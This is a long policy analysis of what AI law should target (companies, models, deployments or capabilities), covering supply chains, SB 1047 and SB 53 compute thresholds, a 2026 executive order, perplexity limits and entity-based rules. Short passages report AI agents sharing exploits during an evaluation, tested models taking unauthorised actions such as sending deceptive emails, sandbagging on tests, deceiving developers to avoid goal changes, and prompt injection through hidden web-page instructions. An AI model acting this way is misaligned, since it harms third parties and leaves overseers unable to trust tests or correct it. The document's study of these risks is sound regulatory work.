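# Choosing what AI law regulates: the company, the model, the deployment or the capability

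## How an AI model reaches its users and what a law can attach to

AI law consists of the statutes, regulations and orders that put duties on people and companies because they build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Typical duties are to test a product, publish information about it, report accidents and keep it out of certain uses. Legislators have to decide what such a law applies to, or its regulated object. This object can be a company (every developer above a certain size), a model (every model above a certain scale), a deployment (every use of AI in hiring) or a capability (every model that can find and exploit software flaws).

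The choice of what to regulate matters largely because several companies usually share the work of building an AI product and selling it to the public. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe a product with at least four contributors, not counting suppliers of data or computing power. They conclude that this division of labour makes it less clear who must control quality and who is liable.

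### From the training run to the user

The supply chain starts with the developer, the organisation that trains the model. Training is a long calculation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Developers rely on other companies even at this stage. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company Scale AI has prepared or labelled training data for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

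A developer that keeps its model's weights private usually sells access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to a server, which runs the model and returns the answer, so the customer never holds the weights. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, found that sellers of such services typically make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, bill by the request, and use standard-form contracts, at least with smaller customers. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can download and run these open-weight models.

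A host or a reseller may stand between the developer and the customer. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access, while a reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs. Documents collected by Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI serving its models across Google Cloud, IBM renting OpenAI models when a client's application needs a larger model, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, using OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the last case, Microsoft stands between OpenAI and the company that uses its model. One company can also have several roles. Google trains its own models, hosts OpenAI's and has invested in the rival developer Anthropic, so a law that assigned each company a single role would misclassify Google.

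A downstream modifier changes a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the modifier can do this without knowing how the developer built the original, and that the developer need not know what the modifier intends to use it for. An application builder then puts the model into a product with a user interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a database. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of university exam-proctoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

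The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work or decisions, such as a university, bank or hospital. The result, such as a mark or a refusal, then reaches a person who had no part in producing it.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known failures; little about final uses | The weights, and access for as long as it keeps them private |
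| Host | Its direct customers and the traffic on its servers | Access, and filters around the model |
| Reseller | Its own customers | Contract terms and the customer list |
| Downstream modifier | Its own training examples and the altered model's behaviour | The weights of its own version |
| Application builder | Its own instructions, data and design | Everything around the model, and which model to use |
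| Deployer | The people affected and the results in practice | Whether and how to use the product |

Knowledge about an AI system and power over it are split among the parties in the supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the companies between the developer and the deployer are often smaller and less technically able than the developer, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The deployer knows its own setting best but may not know about failures the developer has already found.

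System prompts are standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that if the model starts treating some group of people worse, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another organisation's, or a combination of the two.

### The model and the system around it

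A system prompt changes what users get but not the model's weights, so whether it counts as a change to the model depends on how "model" is defined. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term, but only 43 of an AI model. Most of the official definitions derive from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose drafters deliberately left liability out of their definition. The European Union's legislators later aligned their definition of a system with the OECD's, in an Act that gives separate duties to suppliers of models and suppliers of systems.

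Sun and colleagues propose distinguishing the model from the system by their technical components. A model consists of trained parameters (weights) and their architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for exchanging inputs and outputs with the outside world, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. The small trained add-ons produced by low-compute fine-tuning are therefore part of the model. System prompts, searchable databases and the setting for how random the answers are belong to the system.

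Filters that block harmful requests are harder to assign to either the model or the system. Under the paper's classification, a filter with trained parameters may count as part of the model, but its discussion of EU law puts output filters firmly in the system. Companies blur the line further by selling a model and its filters together as a "model". Sun and colleagues sensibly propose that the seller of any product that contains a model should keep a model supplier's duties, whatever else is in the package.

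Courts and regulators have already had to decide who is responsible for which part of an AI product. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had used another company's language model and argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. The court held them responsible for the result after examining what they had added, including altered system prompts, the configuration of the safety limits and the design of the interaction. The case shows a court assigning fault by component, but the developers had appealed by January 2026, so it is weak support for a general rule.

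Italy's data protection authority temporarily halted ChatGPT in 2023, partly on the grounds that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order stopped the service, but the disputed data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, and never said publicly whether it had removed the data. The authority had to deal with only one company because OpenAI supplied both the model and the service. If an application builder had run the service on a rented model, the order would have applied to a company that had no control over the training.

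### Trigger, duty holder and duty

Wang and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose model is a good target for regulation. The same model can screen job applicants, draft contracts and write children's stories. The first use raises worries about discrimination, the second about invented content and client confidentiality, and the third about what is suitable for a child. No single regulatory aim covers all of these. The uses share technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, but rules based on those features end up broad and shallow. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate uses and their effects. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that, for the most advanced AI, statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

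The objection from Wang and colleagues is convincing for harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring. It seems weaker for dangers that accompany the model in any setting, such as skill at breaking into computers, where the deployer's line of business is a poor guide to the risk.

Part of the dispute also comes from treating three decisions as one. Legislators decide what fact makes the law apply (the trigger), which person or company must then act (the duty holder), and what that party has to do (the duty).

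California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates companies, but whether it applies depends on how much computation was used to train a model. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the definition of a frontier developer, the company the Act regulates, as one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. The company's duties include adopting a written governance framework and reporting safety incidents.

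Legislators can change any one of these choices without changing the others. They could keep the 10^26 threshold but put the reporting duty on the cloud company that rents out the processors. They could keep developers as the duty holders but use revenue as the trigger. They could also change only the duty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 relies on transparency and is much narrower than SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill that also dealt with the largest models.

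Deciding what triggers a law also leaves open who must comply with it. According to Orrick, the count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model ends up with a model above the threshold. The count does not determine whether that company has "trained" a frontier model.

### How concentrated the chain is

A law could reach most AI products by regulating a handful of companies if those companies were part of nearly every chain. The broadest evidence so far comes from a map that Cen and colleagues published in November 2026. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for each one's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from the pages who supplied, financed or worked with whom. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700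 organisations, of which 4,520 appeared often enough to be included in most of the analysis.

The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the recorded ties. Ties across the whole network of 3,677 companies are as concentrated as they would be if 51 equally connected companies held them all. The equivalent number is about 28 out of 1,204 companies for ties that concern models, and about 18 out of 740 for chips and computing.

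To find chokepoints, they used an algorithm to group organisations that had many partners in common, then counted each one's partners outside its group. Google had the most, 574, ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and Anthropic. A failure at one of these companies could spread between parts of the industry that otherwise have few connections.

The ranking partly reflects how the researchers searched. The fifteen best-connected organisations were all among the 36 names the researchers started with. They searched in English from San Francisco and missed private deals. A tie is any relationship reported in a public document, whatever its value, so the shares do not measure revenue or use. The data extraction looks sound. Of 50 randomly chosen entries, 45 matched their source in every field, one had a wrong status, and the researchers could not check the other four.

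The paper's claim that concentration is rising is weaker. The top tenth's share trended upward, but so did the equivalent number of equal companies, and a higher number means a more even spread, according to the paper.

For a legislator, the map's larger drawback is that it has the most detail on the big developers and little on small resellers, application builders and deployers, whose place in the chain is the hardest to trace from outside.

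### The accountability horizon and the accountability gap

The companies inside a chain do not see much more of it, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but beyond that it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. A developer therefore cannot assess the risks of uses it doesn't know about, and a deployer cannot assess training it had no part in. They conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough of both development and deployment to manage the risk reliably, which is a problem for laws that rely on risk assessment. Checks on customers' identity and purpose, like those banks make, would let companies see further along the chain, but only by a step or two.

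Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings fail to travel down the chain. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers are combined. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that combining components can produce behaviour that an audit of any one of them would miss. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), every boundary between organisations also gives each of them a chance to pass the blame to another.

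"Accountability gap" is a common phrase for the result, and writers use it loosely. For comparing laws it helps to fix it by four tests. A failure falls into an accountability gap when no party passes all of them:

1. The law names the party as responsible.
2. The party knows of the problem.
3. The party can fix it.
4. The regulator can reach the party.

The second and third tests belong together because, as Reed and colleagues report from earlier legal work, coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. A law can meet the first test and still fail the third. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the draft EU AI Act for this in 2023, because a customer who used a rented AI service for a new purpose could have become accountable for how someone else had trained it. A law is most likely to fail the fourth test across borders, since some laws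 claim to cover foreign companies but can be difficult to enforce abroad.

Suppose a university's exam-proctoring software keeps failing to recognise students with darker skin. The software company rents its face recognition from a developer in another country, and the law holds the university responsible for the tools it uses. The university receives the complaints and is subject to the regulator's authority. It can drop the product, but that protects only its own students and leaves the fault in place for every other customer. The software company could switch supplier, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the rented service or in its own settings, and the law does not name it. The developer could retrain the model, but nobody has told it about the problem, its contract disclaims responsibility, and the regulator has no authority over it. If the university had a duty to pass complaints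 up the supply chain, the developer would learn of the problem, but the law would still not name the developer and the regulator would still have no authority over it.

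## SB 1047 and the 2026 executive order: duties triggered by a model's compute or capability

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have put duties on the developers of very large AI models. It identified these models mainly by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also selects models by a property of the model itself, but it uses their tested skill at attacking computer systems.

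### The line at 10^26 operations

SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations in total. The unit, FLOP (floating-point operation), is easily confused with FLOPS, which means operations per second. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise the bill's trigger at length, give the threshold as a rate. A data centre that performs 10^19 operations per second takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. One that runs at half the speed takes about 232 days, and its model falls under the same rule.

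A developer can estimate the total in advance. For ordinary language models the standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more.

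Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 6 × 10^24, and six times that is 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is a little over a third of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26, but well above EU law's threshold of 10^25. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. For those models, N is the number of parameters used per token, which can be far below the advertised size.

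### What the bill required and how its trigger changed

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain kinds of events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms. If a developer's failure to comply led to a critical harm, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

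The bill's duties concerned danger, but they were triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used it as a stopgap threshold for reporting requirements until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

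The bill's definition of a covered model changed substantially during 2024, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the versions. The version that the California Senate passed in May covered a model if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The drafters added the benchmark clause because, as training methods improve, later developers may get the same performance from far fewer operations.

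Critics then argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it several times. The final text dropped the benchmark clause and covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

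| Example model | May 2024 version | Final version, with its initial thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $200 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $80 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations, with performance to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered, if one could reasonably expect that performance | Not covered |

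The cost test made no difference at 2024 prices, because a run of more than 10^26 operations already cost over $100 million. It would have mattered once compute became cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halves, a developer can perform twice as many operations for the same money, so the dollar threshold determines which models are covered, and the amount of compute a developer can use without any duties grows as prices fall. The cost test was meant to exclude models that were cheap to train, whereas the May version was meant to include strong models even if they needed little compute.

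Very few downstream modifiers would have met the fine-tuning test. Reaching 3 × 10^25 operations with a 400-billion-parameter model would mean training it on another 12.5 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the training text in the example above.

### Objections to counting operations

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models of the time at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini fell below SB 1047's threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects only months later.

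These models also perform better on many tasks when they have longer to work. A count of training compute leaves out inference compute, the operations used to run a model. Two customers can therefore get quite different abilities from the same model because one pays for more computing time.

The training total itself has become harder to define. When legislators first took up compute thresholds, the common view was that pretraining used about 99% of the operations. By 2025 industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20% and expected it to rise. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that a legal definition would have to settle:

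- Developers use models to write practice material, known as synthetic data, for other models. A law has to say whether the operations spent on writing it count.
- Training runs often fail partway, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. The lost work may or may not count towards the total.
- If a model goes on learning after release, running it and training it become hard to separate.
- A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a strong model below the line.

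Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can by itself raise the total noticeably. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, since the model makes predictions without updating its parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example had learned partly from ten trillion tokens written by another model of its size, generating those tokens would have taken 8 × 10^24 operations. Including them would raise the total by more than a fifth, from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25.

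Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that these questions can be answered, but each has several defensible answers. Two states with the same threshold in their statutes could answer them differently, so a model could be covered in only one of the states. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps its model below it, and a regulator who suspects this has to audit the training records.

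The problem they raise about groups of models is harder to fix with better drafting. Developers increasingly split a large task among dozens or hundreds of small models that work in parallel. Each can be far below the threshold, and running more copies of a model adds nothing to its training compute. A rule that applies to each model separately therefore treats a thousand copies working together the same as a single copy.

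Developers seldom publish their training totals, so outsiders can only estimate how many models have passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations. In 2025 the public did not know whether even o1 or o3 had passed 10^26. The clearest evidence on whether 10^26 still marks the frontier comes from Anthropic. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the state of the art.

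McCandlish spoke generally and gave no figures for particular models. A single run may also leave out earlier or later training that a statute would count. Even so, the statement is evidence against the threshold, which was meant to cover the generation after GPT-4 but apparently would have missed most of one leading developer's models two years later. The benchmark clause that the Assembly removed would probably have covered the strongest of them.

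### How far the replies go

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a developer can measure training compute, a regulator can verify it, and both can estimate it before training begins. A developer that plans to cross the compute threshold therefore knows months ahead that it will need a safety plan. Critics of compute thresholds have not identified another property of models with the same practical advantage. The number of parameters and the size of the training set are also measurable, but they track performance less closely and are easier to manipulate.

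A high threshold also spares small firms. When a model must cost more than $100 million to train before it meets the threshold, a start-up or university laboratory cannot meet it by accident and does not need a lawyer to check. This argument is sound on cost, but it works only if cheap models are safe, and o1-mini is a reason to doubt that they are.

Legislators usually deal with outdated thresholds by letting a regulator change them. Under the final text of SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds from 1 January 2027, with the original numbers staying in force until it acted. The agency could have raised the compute threshold freely, but lowering it would have had little effect, because only a new statute could change the separate test that training cost more than $100 million. Suppose the agency had noticed in 2027 that strong models needed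 only 3.6 × 10^25 operations and had lowered the threshold to 10^25. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, such a model costs $36 million to train, so the law still would not have covered it.

Without the cost test, a regulator could restore coverage by lowering the compute threshold. The lower threshold would also cover many older or weaker models that used a lot of compute, and the regulator would spend its limited staff on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute to become a worse proxy however often the threshold is updated, because more of the progress comes from later training, inference compute and better methods. They seem right about rules meant to identify the most dangerous models. But a low compute threshold still has considerable advantages for a simple reporting rule, where including too many models does little harm.

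### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something dangerous, rather than using compute as a proxy. Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, contained one alongside its compute threshold. It described models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control. A model met this description even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

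Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a narrower subject. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency for communications and code-breaking, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model could be excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking and remain outside the category.

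The order does not oblige developers to do anything with a covered frontier model. It told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model in development qualifies;
2. give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

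Under the last clause of the same section, none of this can be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow, and that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

Voluntary testing began before the June order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre examine their models before release. The June order added an official category with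 a threshold and gave the decision to an intelligence agency, with NIST in a consulting role.

The framework was ready in early August. Officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, then declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, drawing on people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they show state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk.

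Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is strange for a test based on capability. A model's ability to break into a power company's network doesn't depend on whether its weights are open, and a developer cannot withdraw open weights after release. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Companies that release weights also have a complaint, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

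Little more about the scheme has since become public. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had attacked the government for disclosing so little about its tests (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 29 September the White House announced a further order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

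### Problems with testing for capability

Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres already doing classified work for the Department of Defense, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. The agencies would still make the final decision.

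The proposal would improve the tests but take more time. The benchmark would remain secret, so a developer would still have to ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model under the executive order. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a published test of hacking skill might help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. Still, under SB 1047 a developer can calculate whether a model would be covered before it buys any computing time.

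Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous capabilities trigger legal duties, developers have a reason to avoid investigating those capabilities or disclosing what they find. The public relies heavily on developers for this knowledge, so a badly designed trigger could leave everyone knowing less. The strength of the incentive depends on the consequences of a positive result. Under the June order, the consequence is at most a 30-day government review that the developer can refuse, and government approval might even help sales. If a capability threshold led to a ban on release, developers would have a much stronger incentive to test less thoroughly. A statute could reduce that incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, but it would then have to use another criterion, such as the developer's size, to determine who must test.

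Capability thresholds also raise a timing problem, because a developer cannot fully test a model before it is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some abilities remain indeterminate until training is complete, and perhaps afterwards. A capability threshold can therefore govern release, but it comes too late for precautions needed during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

A company may keep a trained model in-house for months before preparing it for release. The loss curves Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 describes the November model as clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. The June order counts its 30 days back from release to trusted partners, so a model the company uses only internally has no release date to count from.

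Two incidents in 2026 show why this period matters. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving one another notes and sharing partial exploits. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so the number is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. But in both cases the harm occurred during testing, which regulators are supposed to be able to rely on to learn whether a model is dangerous.

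Test results can also understate what a model can do, because they depend on the tools, instructions and computing time the evaluator gave it. If a customer later supplies better tools or lets the model work for longer, it may cross a threshold that it did not reach in testing.

A low score is even harder to interpret if the model can tell a test from real work, because it may deliberately do badly. Recognising the test doesn't by itself distort the result of a hacking benchmark, since the model either breaks into the target or doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed by further training, though researchers dispute how well this predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators can make deliberate failure harder by training a copy of the model to succeed at the task. This requires access to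 the weights or the developer's help, and even then a high score would be much better evidence than a low one.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

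L = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

perplexity = e^L

L is called the loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, and lower values are better.

Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mainly put it to use. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also reflects improvements that don't show up in a count of operations. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the operation count falls but the perplexity stays the same.

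OpenAI published the scores of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and about 14% a year afterward. A regulator who relied on a fixed compute threshold could easily have missed this sudden change if much of it came from better methods.

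Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) summarises it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

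Perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 64. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 64. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but a developer whose training data happened to resemble the test text would still have an advantage. The blogger thezvi (2026) raises both problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and suggests that tracking successive models from the same company would be useful even before anyone solves them.

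A more basic objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4, though it was almost three years newer and far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly compares GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

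Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He regards loss as an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on loss would also push laboratories to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems because it can teach a model to pursue things its developers did not intend. Lorica adds another concern from Kaplan's reply, that a laboratory held at a limit could use the wait to find better ways to train.

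Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious for a legislator, because a trigger based on loss could change how developers build models, possibly for the worse, and not merely miss some of them. The same criticism applies to compute thresholds that leave out part of the later training. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but OpenAI's own numbers support the claim that loss misses a large part of capability.

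One advantage of perplexity over capability tests is that a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop when the model reaches a limit, before the system is finished. It could therefore serve as an early warning that fuller testing is needed, even if it cannot replace the tests.

### Who owes the duty

A law that uses compute totals, perplexity scores or benchmark results to decide which models it covers must still specify who holds the duties. SB 1047 placed them on developers, and its fine-tuning rule determined when a modified version became a separate covered model. The rule was crude because it measured the amount of further training and ignored what the model learned from it, but anyone modifying a model could at least check whether their version met the threshold.

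Executive Order 14409 refers to "AI developers" without defining them. The term is clear enough when one company trains, tests and releases a model. The order issued ten days later, on 12 June 2026, avoided the question of who counts as a developer by naming particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid it by starting from the companies that spend the most on AI research.

Suppose a developer trains a closed model that scores just below the NSA's threshold, and releases it. A security firm pays to fine-tune the model on thousands of examples of software flaws and connects it to tools for scanning networks. A cloud company runs the altered version on its servers, and a reseller offers it to customers abroad. The altered version would score above the threshold. The developer has never tested it, the cloud company sees only traffic, and the reseller knows little more than who its customers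 are. The security firm knows what it has built but may not think of itself as an AI developer, and it cannot look up the threshold, which is classified. The framework is voluntary, so none of the four has to go to the government, and the order does not say which of them should.

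## The FRONTIER Act and three state laws: duties on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI law to the companies that spend the most on research, regardless of which models they train. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. In 2025, they counted five to ten American firms working at the frontier.

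The laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois are hybrids that start from a compute threshold and then give heavier duties to larger companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would do much the same nationally.

### The case for regulating the company

A regulator can check a company's spending in its accounts, and the list of firms that spend a billion dollars a year changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Because the sample wording includes planned spending, a company's duties can begin before it starts its large training runs.

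Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is about the kind of risk, and they make it by comparing medicines with banks. American law regulates medicines one product at a time. Developing a drug takes years, the process changes little, and once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions don't usually make it more dangerous. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the bank itself, often with stricter rules for larger banks.

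They think an AI developer is more like a bank. A model that hundreds of millions of people use faces new attacks after its release, such as web pages with hidden instructions that trick an AI agent into revealing its user's data. Its safety depends on whether the developer keeps watching for and responding to these attacks. The comparison works well for models behind an API, but less well for open-weight models. A developer that has published its weights has even less control over the copies than a drug company, which can recall a batch.

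Some dangers at an AI company don't come from any particular model. For example, a developer might discover a much more efficient training method and guard it badly, and a foreign government might steal it and train its own powerful model. Rules about how the developer handles its models would not cover the theft. They also wouldn't cover a failure to vet an employee who later sabotages the company's safety systems, or a decision by managers to quietly abolish an internal safeguard.

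Internal use raises a similar problem. If a developer uses a model only in-house, to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the trading systems and staff around it. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new model". Developers fine-tune, merge and extend their models all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in its systems, and report separately before any decision that adds a substantial risk, regardless of how it labels that decision.

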